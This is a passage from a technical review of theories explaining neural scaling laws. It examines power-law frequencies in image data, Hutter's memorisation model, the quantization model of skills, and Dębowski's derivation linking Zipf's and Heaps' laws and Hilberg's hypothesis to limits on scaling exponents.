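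The spectrum is very useful for a theory of learning because it gives a complete ranked list with a measurable exponent, and no annotator has to decide what counts as an item. It does not measure how rare a pattern is, since a faint pattern can be present in every picture. It also does not show how much the right answer depends on each direction, which a theory must include to predict a learning curve from the spectrum. If the labels depended only on the ten strongest directions, the rest of the power law would be irrelevant to the task.

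### Counts of objects

Object frequencies are closer to what the original argument requires, because objects, like words, can be common or rare. Greene (2013), in *Statistics of high-level scene context*, counted objects in 3,499 photographs of 16 kinds of scene, from kitchens to mountains. Four people outlined and named 48,167 objects, which had 617 different labels after cleaning. Eight labels occurred more than 1,000 times, while 22.7% occurred only once. Sky appeared in 66% of the scenes, trees in 39% and buildings in 33%. The ten objects found in the most scenes account for about 43% of all labelled objects.

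Greene's counts fit Zipf's law only loosely, though she describes the frequencies as following it. Buildings are the most common object, with 3,994 occurrences, so the law predicts about 2,000 for the second most common object and about 800 for the fifth. But there are 3,680 trees, and at least five kinds of object occur more than 2,300 times. The law also predicts about six occurrences for even the rarest of the 617 labels, but about 140 labels have just one. The curve is flatter than Zipf's law for common objects and steeper for rare ones, much like the curve for English words.

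As a result, the roughly 140 labels that occur only once account for 0.3% of the objects. A network that never learned to recognise these objects would have only a slightly higher average error, unless mistakes on rare objects counted much more than other mistakes.

*LVIS*, by Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, describes a larger collection built to test whether programs can find rare objects. In the first 5,000 images, annotators marked about 11 objects per image, from 977 categories in total. The average category had 57 marked objects, but the median category had nine. New categories kept appearing as more images were annotated, so the share of categories with few examples shrank slowly. Gupta and colleagues assumed a Zipfian distribution of categories rather than testing for it. They also describe an earlier collection, ADE20K, which has about 3,000 categories of objects, stuff regions and parts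 in 25,000 images. Most of those categories have too few examples for training and testing, so its benchmark uses only the 100 most common.

Zhu, Anguelov and Ramanan (2014), in *Capturing long-tail distributions of object subcategories*, argue that within object categories, too, a few subcategories are common and many are rare. They trained tens of thousands of templates for the objects in a standard benchmark, and let subcategories share examples so that the rare ones had enough training data. Performance improved most for objects whose appearance varies a lot. This supports the idea that rare subcategories matter for recognition, though it doesn't establish that their frequencies follow a power law.

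### What the counts depend on

Someone has to decide which objects in a photograph count as the same kind. Greene's annotators typed 1,767 different labels. Much of the reduction to 617 came from correcting spelling and merging synonyms, but 40% of the changes replaced a specific description with a general one, such as "side view of car" with "car". Under Zhu and colleagues' approach, a side view of a car could well be its own subcategory. Greene reports that the overall shape of the curve does not depend strongly on the cleaning. The number of rare labels clearly does, though, and a theory of scaling would need that number.

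Other labelling rules affect the counts too. Greene's annotators did not label parts such as chair legs, and often gave a group of small objects one label, so a shelf of books might count once. In LVIS, annotators had to choose from a fixed list of 1,723 categories, which limits how long the tail can get. Gupta and colleagues also capped common categories by marking all of a category's objects in no more than 1% of the images. People make up about 30% of the labelled objects in COCO, where LVIS gets its images, but the cap removes most of that peak. The LVIS curve is therefore useful evidence that many categories are rare, but it is not a good basis for estimating an exponent.

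The choice of pictures matters at least as much. Greene chose eight indoor and eight outdoor kinds of scene, with at least 94 photographs of each. If more of the photographs had been of kitchens, sky would have appeared less often. The photographs came from the web, books and personal collections, and people usually photograph things they find attractive or interesting. Greene also assembled 1,220 pictures that users had uploaded to a labelling website, and found them less idealised than the main set, with more ordinary snapshots of people's own offices, kitchens and streets. Neither set samples what a person sees in a day. This may not matter for a network, since it learns from the pictures it is given, but its training set could have a different exponent from either of Greene's sets.

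### Visual words

Researchers can avoid human labels by using a neural network to define the items. In *Three Laws of Statistical Linguistics Emerging in images*, Tsai, Wang and colleagues (2025) used VGG-19, an image-recognition network containing thousands of small pattern detectors called kernels. They treated each kernel as a word and counted each place in the image where it responded strongly as one occurrence of that word. The counts for nine images gave nearly straight lines on logarithmic axes, which they take as evidence that Zipf's law holds in images.

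This evidence is weak because it comes from only nine images and the measure of fit was R², which is also high for many curves that are not power laws. Tsai and colleagues also tested a related law, about how the number of distinct words grows with the length of a text. That result depended on the order in which they added the kernels, so they tried 100 random orders and kept the one with the best fit. Blurring the images or adding noise left R² above 0.94 for both laws. Tsai and colleagues see this as a sign of robustness, but if the curve remains after much of the image's content is removed, it may be produced more by the network than by the image.

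Chan, Corona and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens*, used much more data and got a different result. They studied the programs that convert images into tokens for models that handle both pictures and text. These programs replace each patch of an image with a code from a fixed set of between 1,024 and 16,384. Single codes did not follow Zipf's law. Most occurred about equally often, and nearly the whole vocabulary appeared within the first 100 images. Sequences of three or more codes, read row by row, fitted the law better. Chan and colleagues suggest that the programs spread information across codes instead of building a core vocabulary.

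As with text, the frequency curve depends on how engineers divide the data into tokens. The image codes given to a model may include no rare tokens, even though the pictures contain rare objects.

### Collections with equal categories

Many image collections used in research have no rare categories because their builders deliberately kept the category sizes similar. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 categories with roughly 700 to 1,300 training images in each. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images in each of its 100 categories.

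These collections help test the argument from rarity. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* reports scaling exponents for small networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of pictures in every category, so a larger network can't be improving by learning rarer categories. It could still be learning rarer subcategories, because equal category sizes don't balance the poses, viewpoints and backgrounds within each category. It could also be learning fainter patterns, because the covariance spectrum of CIFAR-100 still falls off as a power law.

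## The frequency view: scaling adds rarer items

The simplest model of the frequency view has no neural network in it, only a learner that memorises everything it sees.

### A learner that memorises

The error of a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters usually falls as D^-1/2 or D^-1, where D is the number of training examples, because more data only makes the model's estimates more precise. Large neural networks improve more slowly. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, conjectured that the slower rates require data of unbounded complexity, so that there is always something new to learn, and looked for the simplest model that would produce these rates.

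Hutter's model has an infinite list of items, each with one correct label. The items could be words and the labels their parts of speech. Each training example is a random item together with its label, and item k comes up with probability p_k. The learner stores every pair it sees, so it gets a test item right only if that item was in the training data.

The chance that D random draws all miss item k is (1-p_k)^D, and the chance that the test item is k is p_k. The expected error is therefore

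error = Σ p_k (1-p_k)^D

where the sum runs over all items. It is also the chance that the next animal an ecologist catches belongs to a species not caught before.

If p_k ∝ k^-(1+α), the exponent follows in three steps.

1. An item with probability 1/D has about a 37% chance of being absent from the training data. For an item five times as common the chance is under 1%, and for one a tenth as common it is about 90%. The learner therefore knows roughly those items with p_k above 1/D.
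2. Setting p_n = 1/D gives the rank of the last item it is likely to know, n ∝ D^(1/(1+α)).
3. Items beyond rank n make up a share of all occurrences proportional to n^-α, which is D^(-α/(1+α)).

The error therefore falls as D^-α_D, where α_D = α/(1+α). This exponent is 0.5 when α = 1 and only 0.09 when α = 0.1. Hutter's simulations gave nearly the same exponents.

In this model, a power-law learning curve is also weak evidence of power-law data. If the item probabilities fall exponentially with rank, the error still follows a power law, with an exponent of 1. The error falls exponentially only if the list of items is finite. Within this model, a small exponent is the sign of a heavy tail.

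Hutter tried the model on the first 20,469 words of a book from the Calgary Corpus, a set of files for testing compression programs. More than half of the distinct words occurred only once. The predicted learning curve was close to a power law at first, but the error then fell faster because the vocabulary was finite and few new words were left to learn. Hutter also pointed out that α is about 0 for words, and the formula then gives an exponent of 0, meaning no improvement. The formula fails there because an exact 1/k law can't hold for an infinite list.

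Random errors in the labels would add a floor to the loss and another term that shrinks as 1/D for the usual loss functions, but they would not change the exponent. A more serious limitation is that the learner has infinite memory, so the model can't explain why larger networks do better. Hutter called the model "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning, but thought it captured at least one true reason for scaling with data.

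### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extended the idea to networks of limited size. In place of items to memorise they put quanta, which can be facts or skills. To continue the text "2534 + 7261 =", for instance, a network is better off learning to add than memorising every possible sum. (The name alludes to Max Planck's energy quanta, and has nothing to do with the other meaning of quantization in machine learning, storing numbers at low precision.)

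The model rests on three hypotheses:

1. Many prediction tasks break down into quanta that a network has either learned or not learned, and its performance depends on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained networks learn the most useful ones first. Scaling up adds more quanta in the same order.
3. The frequencies with which the quanta are useful for prediction follow a power law, p_k ∝ k^-(1+α).

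Suppose that each prediction depends on one quantum, and that the average loss is b if the network lacks that quantum and a if it has it. A network with the first n quanta then has the loss

L = a + (b-a) Σ p_k, summed over all k > n

The sum is the share of predictions that need a quantum the network lacks, so the loss above its floor, a, falls as n^-α. The remaining step is to work out how n grows with each resource.

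If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters N, and α_N = α. For data, Michaud and colleagues assumed that a network needs a fixed number τ of relevant examples to learn each quantum. The last quantum it learns has D·p_n = τ, so n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)) and α_D = α/(1+α), as in Hutter's model. For training steps, they assumed that the number of steps needed to learn quantum k is proportional to 1/p_k, because the training signal for a rare quantum is weaker. The exponent for training steps is therefore also α/(1+α).

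With α = 0.5, a model with ten times the parameters holds ten times as many quanta, which leaves 32% of the excess loss. Training on ten times the data adds fewer quanta, only 4.6 times as many, because each further quantum is rarer than the last. This leaves 46% of the excess loss. Lowering that to 32% with data alone would take about 32 times as much data.

Both exponents therefore depend only on one unknown, α, and eliminating it gives α_D = α_N/(1+α_N). This relation can be compared with measured exponents without a list of quanta. The model also has a wider scope than Hutter's. It derives the laws for parameters, data and computation from a single assumption about the data, which is why *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) adopts it for game-playing networks.

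### Five hundred parity problems

Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial task designed to satisfy the hypotheses about the data. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is 1, and its position specifies which of 500 subtasks to perform. Each subtask has its own set of three positions among the other 100 bits, and the correct output is whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. The network must learn the positions from examples. The subtasks' frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4.

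Parity is a good choice because someone who knows only two of the three bits can do no better than guess. Also, nothing learned on one subtask helps with the others, apart from the idea of parity itself.

The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, and the fixed training sets ranged from 10,000 to 5 million examples. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped quickly. These drops came roughly in order from the most frequent subtask to the least, and the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, approximately as a power law in parameters, data and training steps. In the interview *Eric Michaud on the Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud summarized the whole paper by saying that a smooth loss curve can be an average over many small, sudden changes.

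The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can produce a scaling law in this way. It can't show that text is like this, because the discreteness and the power law were built in.

Even here, the exponents did not match the theory well. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.29, but the measured exponent was 0.45. Michaud and colleagues found that learning time grew as p_k^-0.81 rather than p_k^-1, so rare subtasks took less time than expected. Using 0.81 in the derivation raises the prediction to 0.35, which explains only part of the gap. Some of the rest may arise because the theory assumes endless quanta, whereas with only 500 subtasks the curve has to steepen as the network approaches the end of the list.

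When they varied α, the parameter exponent was below α for small values of α and above it for large ones. The data exponent was well above the prediction when α was small. But the number of subtasks learned did grow about as D^(1/(1+α)) when they also counted subtasks that the network learned after its average test loss passed its minimum.

### Models with exact solutions

Michaud and colleagues assumed that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) derived this relationship and the scaling exponents in a simplified model of the same parity task.

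In this model, each skill has two adjustable numbers whose product is the skill's strength. Each number grows at a rate proportional to the other. Growth is slow while both are small, speeds up as they increase, and stops once the skill is learned, so the strength follows an S-shaped curve. Learning a skill takes time proportional to 1/p_k. The sudden drop in loss on each subtask therefore comes from the model's layered structure, where one layer's progress speeds up the other's, and doesn't require skills to be all-or-nothing.

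Nam and colleagues also found how best to divide a computing budget C, which they define as the number of parameters N times the training time. Training should last just long enough for the network to learn the rarest skill it has room for. Training time then grows as N^(1+α), the budget grows as N^(2+α), and the loss falls as C^(-α/(2+α)). With α = 0.5, the exponents are as follows.

| Resource | Exponent | Value at α = 0.5 | Excess loss left after a tenfold increase |
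|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | α | 0.50 | 32% |
| Data | α/(1+α) | 0.33 | 46% |
| Training time | α/(1+α) | 0.33 | 46% |
| Computation | α/(2+α) | 0.20 | 63% |

These theorems describe a model that already contains the skills and only has to strengthen them, whereas a real network has to find them first. To allow for this, Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on one parity skill and fitted a single constant, which slowed their model by a factor of 22. They then used the model to predict when a two-layer network would learn each of five skills with α = 0.6. They varied training time, data or width, calibrating the model separately on the first skill for each, and its predictions followed the network's curves well. A transformer, the kind of network used for language, gave an equivalent result for training time. This is better evidence than the proofs that the simplified model is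 relevant to real networks, although five parity problems is a small test.

Other proofs deal with storage. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) studies a memory that resembles the inner layers of a transformer. It gives every input and output a random vector of length d, and stores each input-output pair by adding the outer product of their vectors to one d-by-d matrix. To recall an output, it multiplies the matrix by the input's vector and picks the output with the highest score. Random vectors overlap slightly, so the pairs interfere with each other, and errors become more common as more pairs are stored.

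*A Tale of Tails* (2024) gives their result as a sum of two terms. One falls as the number of examples grows, with Hutter's exponent α/(1+α). The other falls as a power of d that depends on how strongly the memory stores common pairs compared with rare ones. For one of the schemes, that power is α. Since the matrix has d² entries, the exponent for the number of parameters is then α/2. The quantization model assumes a more efficient memory than this one, with α_N = α.

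*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) analyzes how limited capacity affects a model that predicts each word from the previous one. The model represents each word by a fixed random vector of length N and has N adjustable parameters for each word in the vocabulary. When α is above zero, the part of the error due to limited capacity falls as N^-α, as the frequency view predicts.

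When word frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, that error is proportional to the logarithm of the vocabulary size divided by N. For a vocabulary of 50,000, increasing N from 50 to 500 removes a third of the error, and increasing it to 5,000 removes half of what is left. Each tenfold increase subtracts the same amount, so there is no power law. Enoch and Dohmatob fitted exponents on rank of 0.935 and 0.944 to two collections of English text, which correspond to values of α slightly below zero. Their theory closely matched the errors of models trained on these collections, but the frequencies of single words are outside the range where the power law appears. The frequency view can explain a power law only if the items have a steeper tail than words have over most of their range.

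Frederik Kunstner and Francis Bach proved that when α is positive, the error of the same kind of word-pair model, without the limit on capacity, falls as a power law in the number of gradient descent steps, with exponent α/(1+α). Changing the optimiser changes how training depends on the vocabulary size, so the frequencies alone do not determine how fast a model learns.

### A general version

These models differ in what it means to learn an item, but all of them have a boundary that moves down the list. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, made this boundary the basis of a general theory. They write the loss above the floor as

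L - E = Σ p_k q_k

where q_k runs from 0 for a pattern the network has mastered to 1 for one it knows nothing about. They assume that q_k never decreases with rank, so the network always knows common patterns at least as well as rare ones. If there is a rank n before which nearly every q_k is close to 0 and after which nearly every q_k is close to 1, then the excess loss falls as n^-α, whatever the network or the training method. Deriving a scaling law then only requires knowing how n grows with the resource.

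For parameters, they assume n ∝ N^γ, where γ is at most 1 and measures how efficiently the network uses its parameters, which gives α_N = γα. In the matrix memory above, the scheme whose error falls as d^-α has γ = 1/2. For data, they recover the exponent α/(1+α) and prove that it doesn't depend on how many examples the network needs to learn a pattern, as long as that number is fixed.

This works even if the boundary isn't sharp. In Hutter's model with α = 0.5, an item with a 90% chance of being missing has a rank about eight times that of an item with a 10% chance, regardless of the amount of data. The blurred region therefore widens in proportion to the boundary's rank, so the blur changes the size of the loss but not the exponent.

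Zou and colleagues model the combined loss as the largest of the separate losses due to limited parameters, data and training. They argue that this reconciles the scaling laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann, which would then describe different bottlenecks. This may explain some of the disagreement, but the two teams' different methods already explain much of it.

The theory is a useful simplification because it separates the contribution of the data (α) from that of the network (γ). It also makes the frequency view harder to test, because many values of α can fit a measured α_N when γ is unknown, and because the theory assumes the order of learning rather than deriving it.

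### Why quanta might follow a power law

None of this explains the third hypothesis. Word frequencies have several proposed explanations, but quanta are not words, and similar scaling laws appear in images and other kinds of data. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) proposes that the power law comes from percolation, a model from physics of how randomly placed links form clusters.

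Brill models the possible inputs as points on a high-dimensional grid. Two neighbouring points are linked if the same function gives the right answer at both. A language model, for example, needs different behaviour for sonnets and Python code, so there would be few links between those regions. Brill treats the links as random, arguing that a general-purpose learner receives its inputs in a form with no particular relation to the task's structure. Each cluster of linked points then needs its own function, and Brill identifies these functions with the quanta.

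With few links, all the clusters are small, but with many, one giant cluster takes up much of the grid. At the threshold between the two, cluster sizes follow a power law, and in a grid of six or more dimensions the number of clusters of size s is proportional to s^-5/2 regardless of the details. The idea is attractive because very different kinds of data could then have the same power law without any special mechanism to produce it. The data would not have to be exactly at the threshold. Below it, the largest clusters disappear, but the smaller ones still follow nearly the same law. Brill expects scaling below the threshold to be similar but left the detailed analysis for later.

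Brill derives α = 1 from this, so that the size of the k-th largest cluster falls as k^-2. This step is doubtful because Brill takes a cluster's rank to be proportional to the share of points in clusters at least as large, but rank is the number of such clusters. Using that number gives sizes that fall as k^-2/3, so α would be -1/3. The derivation of n^-α would then fail, because frequencies that fall this slowly have no finite sum over an infinite list. Percolation may therefore explain why clusters have power-law sizes, but it has not yet produced the positive α that the frequency view requires.

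Brill's model also suggests that two other accounts of scaling could both be right, for different data. In the model, a network learns each cluster gradually, fitting the cluster's function more closely as it devotes more capacity to it. If each function is easy to fit, the loss depends mainly on how many clusters the network has reached, as in the quantization model. If the functions are hard to fit, or if one giant cluster dominates, the loss depends on how finely the network can approximate a function on a surface of a given dimension, as in the idea of Kaplan's that Amodei mentioned.

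### The weak assumptions

Michaud and colleagues wrote that discreteness was probably their "riskiest assumption". They found that the loss on most tokens in real language models improves at several scales, which their model can explain only if most tokens depend on many quanta. They conceded that a smooth process might explain this more simply.

The data exponent doesn't depend on items being learned all at once, though. If the error on every item shrinks gradually along the same curve as its examples accumulate, ten times the data moves the pattern of errors down the list by a factor of 10^(1/(1+α)), just as it moves a sharp boundary. The exponent is still α/(1+α), provided that the error on each item falls faster than that power of its own number of examples. Brill's law for data has the same condition. A smooth overall curve therefore can't show whether learning is sudden or gradual,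 and finding out requires measuring the loss on individual tokens.

The assumption of equal benefit matters more. A model that predicts from token frequencies alone has a loss of -log p_k on token k, so learning to predict a rare token lowers the loss more each time the token occurs. Michaud and colleagues found that in this case the loss falls as n^-α multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of n. The factor doesn't change the exponent in the limit of large n, but its effect is noticeable at realistic sizes. With α = 0.5, going from 1,000 quanta to 10,000 leaves 39% of the loss, compared with 32% without the factor, and a power law fitted over that range would have an exponent of about 0.41.

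Assuming that all quanta are the same size is another simplification, since rare skills could easily be more complicated than common ones. If the k-th quantum requires parameters in proportion to k^0.5, then n grows only as N^(2/3), and with α = 0.5 the parameter exponent drops from 0.5 to 0.33. The data exponent is also 0.33, so the relation α_D = α_N/(1+α_N) no longer holds. Data that violated the relation would therefore be evidence against equal sizes at least as much as against the idea that scaling adds rarer items.

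The model also treats parameters and data as separate limits on the number of quanta. In practice, larger networks learn more from the same data, so more of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other.

The assumption that items are independent may be the hardest to defend for language. Michaud and colleagues suggest that quanta might form a hierarchy in which some depend on others, and a network would then learn a common skill only after any rarer skills it depends on. Knowledge also carries over between items, which Hutter's memoriser can't exploit. A network that has learned how English forms plurals can use the plural of a noun it has seen only once, so how soon it learns that plural depends on the frequency of the rule and hardly on that of the noun.

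## From word frequencies to the entropy of text

The models of the frequency view start from a list of separate items, each with its own right answer. Text is a stream of tokens instead, and the loss on it depends on how well earlier tokens predict later ones. The most explicit attempt to get from word frequencies to that loss is by the information theorist Łukasz Dębowski. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, which the Journal of Machine Learning Research published in 2026, proves three implications that form a chain:

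1. If the frequencies of items follow a power law, the number of distinct items in a text grows as a power of its length. This is Heaps' law.
2. If distinct items accumulate in this way, and each has some content to learn, the information that neighbouring stretches of text share also grows as a power of their length. This is Hilberg's hypothesis.
3. If Hilberg's hypothesis holds, no model's loss can approach its floor faster than a certain power of the training data or of the model's size.

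### Heaps' law

Heaps' law describes how vocabulary grows as a text gets longer. The number of distinct words among the first t words is roughly

V(t) ∝ t^β, with β between 0 and 1

With β = 0.8, a text ten times as long has 6.3 times as many distinct words. The law is named after H. S. Heaps, who described it in a 1978 book, though *Do neural nets learn statistical laws behind natural language?* notes that others had reported it earlier.

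The derivation from Zipf's law uses the same reasoning as Hutter's model, in which a learner has encountered roughly t^β different items after t examples, with β = 1/(1+α). The chance that the next token is new therefore falls as t^-(1-β).

As before, α must be above zero. Zipf's original law would give β = 1, with vocabulary growing in proportion to text length, but Dębowski puts the measured β at about 0.8 for novel-length texts. Beyond the bend that Gerlach and Altmann found in English, where α is 0.77, the formula gives a β of about 0.56.

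The rest of the chain needs a guarantee that new items keep appearing fast enough. To prove one, Dębowski assumes that an item that has just occurred isn't too likely to recur. At any given distance, the probability that item k occurs again must be at most a constant times p_k^δ, where p_k is its overall probability and δ is between 0 and 1. If tokens are independent, δ is 1. Words in real text come in bursts, so language may need a smaller δ. The guaranteed rate of new items falls as t^-((1-β)/δ), so a smaller δ can make the guarantee much weaker. With β = 0.8, for example, reducing δ from 1 to 0.5 changes the rate from t^-0.2 to t^-0.4.

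Shuffling all the words in a book leaves its vocabulary the same and hardly changes how quickly new words appear. The random typist's text also follows Heaps' law. The first step of the chain therefore depends on little besides word frequencies, so it provides no evidence that anything in the text is predictable.

### The Santa Fe process

The second step requires the items to have content worth remembering. Dębowski provides such content in a toy text called the Santa Fe process, which he devised while visiting the Santa Fe Institute in 2002.

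One model of text starts with an endless numbered list of yes-or-no facts. A coin flip settles the answer to each one before the text begins. Each sentence then states the number and answer of a randomly chosen fact, as in "fact 17 is true". The probability of choosing fact k is proportional to k^-(1+α). Sentences may repeat but never contradict one another. Hutter rediscovered essentially the same model.

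Suppose a reader knows these rules and the frequencies but none of the answers. However much they read, they can't be sure which fact will come up next. This uncertainty is the irreducible loss, which is about 5.86 nats per sentence when α = 0.25. The reader can predict the answer if they have seen the fact before. Otherwise, the two possible answers are equally likely, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to the loss. The average loss therefore exceeds the irreducible loss by 0.69 nats times the probability that the next fact is new.

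The expected number of different facts met in t sentences is the sum of each fact's chance of having come up:

V(t) = Σ (1 - (1-p_k)^t)

With α = 0.25, β is 0.8 and the formula gives the following.

| Sentences read | Different facts met | Chance that the next fact is new | Loss above the floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 340 | 27% | 0.189 |
| 10,000 | 2,150 | 17% | 0.119 |
| 100,000 | 13,600 | 11% | 0.075 |
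| 1,000,000 | 85,500 | 7% | 0.047 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of sentences read, t, multiplies the loss above the floor by 0.63, so this excess falls as t^-0.2. The total loss falls only from 6.05 nats after a thousand sentences to 5.91 after a million, because nearly all of it is uncertainty about which fact comes next.

### Hilberg's hypothesis

In a Santa Fe text of 2,000 sentences with α = 0.25, about 88 facts come up in both halves. Someone who has read the first half already knows the coin flips that set these facts, so the two halves share about 88 bits of information. In a text of two million sentences, they share about 22,100 bits. The shared information grows as the text's length to the power 0.8, the same exponent as in Heaps' law.

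Hilberg's hypothesis is that real text behaves like this. In its usual modern form, the entropy of a stretch of n tokens is

H(n) ≈ h·n + C·n^β

where C is a constant and h is the entropy rate, the average uncertainty per token that remains however much text came before. It corresponds to the irreducible loss E. The second term is information that a reader has to learn only once. Two neighbouring stretches of n tokens share 2H(n) - H(2n), and since the h·n terms cancel, this is proportional to n^β.

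The random typist's text has no second term. Each keystroke is independent of the others, so the two halves of the text share no information, even though its words follow both Zipf's law and Heaps' law. Getting from Heaps' law to Hilberg's hypothesis therefore requires more than word frequencies.

Dębowski's proof assumes that each token can be rewritten as a Santa Fe pair, a reference to an item together with that item's content. The contents must be independent of the order in which the references appear. Each must also contain at least a fixed amount of information that the contents of earlier items on the list don't reveal. The entropy above the floor is then at least that amount times the rate at which new items appear.

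Shuffling the sentences of a Santa Fe text would make no difference, because their order was already random. But if the answers were shuffled separately from the fact numbers, a fact's earlier answers would no longer help to predict its later ones, even though the numbers would still follow Heaps' law. The second step works because a given fact number always comes with the same answer.

In real text, the content could be facts about the world or the spelling of words. Dębowski also accepts the spelling interpretation, in which someone reading letter by letter has to learn each word's arbitrary spelling once. Shuffling the words of a text preserves their spelling, so the shuffled text could still satisfy Hilberg's hypothesis at the level of letters. The hypothesis could therefore be true of language for a reason that has little to do with grammar or meaning.

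Shared information also depends on what the reader already knows. As Dębowski explained in *A Refutation of Finite-State Language Models through Zipf’s Law for Factual Knowledge* (2021), the sentences of a Santa Fe text are independent for someone who knows all the facts in advance, so for that reader its halves share no information. The paper also describes theorems that don't assume Santa Fe pairs. Roughly, the information shared by two halves of a text is at least the number of distinct yes-or-no facts that one can learn from the text, and at most the total length of the distinct words in it. Counting words therefore gives an upper bound on the shared information but can't show that the halves share any.

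### From shared information to loss

The last step works by counting information and applies to any source that satisfies a version of Hilberg's hypothesis about the gain from additional text.

The amount of training data limits how well a model can predict later text. Under the hypothesis, the per-token entropy of later text given the first t tokens exceeds the floor by an amount proportional to t^-(1-β), and the loss of a model trained on those t tokens can't be lower than that entropy.

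For model size, suppose a model can store n bits.

1. A text of s tokens contains about s^β bits that a reader could learn, ignoring constants.
2. If s is large enough that this is twice what the model can store, the model must miss at least n bits.
3. Since s is proportional to n^(1/β), the loss above the floor is at least proportional to n/s, which is n^-((1-β)/β).

The exponents therefore have upper limits:

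α_D ≤ 1-β and α_N ≤ (1-β)/β

Substituting β = 1/(1+α) turns these limits into α/(1+α) and α, the same values as in the quantization model. With β = 0.8 they are 0.2 and 0.25.

Dębowski's theorem only limits how fast the loss can fall, so even a network that never learned anything would satisfy it. The theorem could explain why scaling is no faster than a power law, but not why real networks improve as quickly as they do. Hutter's memoriser does improve with more data as fast as the theorem allows, but only on a Santa Fe text.

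Dębowski's theorem also uses abstract measures of resources. He measures model size by the information the model stores, and notes that a parameter count is an imperfect guide to this. He measures computation by how unpredictable the trained model is given its training data, but calls the justification for this "more fragile". By this measure, a training procedure with no randomness would use no computation, however long it ran.

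### Evidence from real text

The hypothesis goes back to the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg, who in 1990 replotted Claude Shannon's 1951 results from asking people to guess the next letter of a text. On logarithmic axes, Hilberg saw a roughly straight line with β at about 0.5, but the data covered no more than 100 characters. He also assumed that the entropy rate h was zero, which would make text perfectly predictable in the long run. *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* cites later fits of about 1/2 for texts and 1/4 for classical music, but reports having "no clear idea" how to verify the law for language as a whole.

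Compression programs allow tests on much longer texts. A good compressor predicts each character from what it has already read, and the better its predictions, the fewer bits it needs. The number of bits per character therefore falls towards h as the text gets longer. Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski (2016), in *Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language*, compressed 20 collections of text in six languages, the largest of them 7.8 gigabytes. They fitted three formulas to the results, and these two had the smallest errors:

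| Formula for bits per character | Average β | Average error of fit | 1-β |
|---|---|---|---|
| h + A·n^-(1-β) | 0.771 | 0.0113 | 0.229 |
| exp(h' + A·n^-(1-β)) | 0.876 | 0.0084 | 0.124 |

The first formula follows directly from Hilberg's hypothesis, but the second fits better. Both approach a power law for very long texts, so each implies a limit on the data exponent, and the choice between them changes that limit by nearly a factor of two. Under the second formula, the standard deviation of β across languages was only 0.034. The estimated entropy rate for English was about 1.13 bits per character, which is strong evidence against Hilberg's original claim that the rate is zero.

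Takahira and colleagues also compressed shuffled versions of a *Wall Street Journal* collection. Shuffling the words raised the entropy rate and changed the shape of the curve, but shuffling whole sentences made almost no difference for large samples, which they expected because the compressor relies on short strings of characters. The measured exponent therefore mainly reflects spelling and short phrases and is poor evidence about dependence across paragraphs.

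A compressor's weaknesses can also be mistaken for a property of language. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) reports that estimates from Lempel-Ziv compression, a common method based on repeated strings, grow roughly as a power law even for a simple source with a few parameters. With a better code, the estimates for that source grew only logarithmically, while those for natural language still followed a power law. This is fairly good evidence that language differs from simple random sources, but it doesn't establish the value of β. According to *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013), compression can bound β from above, but there was still no method for bounding it from below. Dębowski's 2021 paper gives upper bounds of 0.8 from compression and 0.5 from human guessing.

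An upper bound on β is not enough to predict a scaling exponent. Under the theorem, α_D is at most 1-β. If β is at most 0.8, that limit is at least 0.2, which doesn't rule out any of the data exponents measured so far. To predict an exponent of 0.2, one must assume both that β equals 0.8 and that networks learn as efficiently as the theorem allows.

In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) used the large language model LLaMA 3.1 405B in place of a compressor. They measured how much better it predicted a passage when it was also given the preceding passage. In old books and Wikipedia, the information shared by the two passages grew as a power law over thousands of tokens. When they split the text into unequal parts, the fitted exponents ranged from about 0.6 to 0.83. They think the true exponents are higher, because even a large model doesn't make full use of long contexts.

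This is better evidence for dependence over long distances, but it concerns a reader who already knows English. For such a reader, the information two passages share is probably specific to the document, such as its characters and subject. The amount of shared information may therefore be a poor measure of what a network still has to learn during training.

### Is the toy text too simple?

The most serious objection to the derivation is that sentence order doesn't matter in a Santa Fe text. With α = 0.25, any two sentences have about a 6% chance of stating the same fact, whether they are adjacent or a million sentences apart. In real text, words are more closely related to nearby words than to distant ones. The proof also requires each fact to add something new, but facts about the world depend on one another, so a reader can often work out a new fact from what they already know.

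Dębowski presents the construction "not as a literal generative model of language" but as an abstraction, and calls a proof under weaker assumptions an important open problem. He points to modified versions of the process that still satisfy Hilberg's hypothesis. In one kind, the facts slowly change, so old sentences gradually become less informative. This makes the toy text more realistic, but the theorem linking Heaps' law to Hilberg's hypothesis covers only facts that stay the same.

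Measuring how correlations between words weaken with distance would not settle the matter. Chen and colleagues constructed two kinds of artificial data in which the information shared by pairs of variables fell with distance as the same power law, but the information shared by whole blocks grew as a power of length in one and only as a logarithm in the other. Dębowski's last step doesn't need the decay of correlations that *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* measures. But in his toy Santa Fe texts, earlier sentences don't help a network that has already learned the facts, whereas real language models predict better when they can see more of the preceding text.

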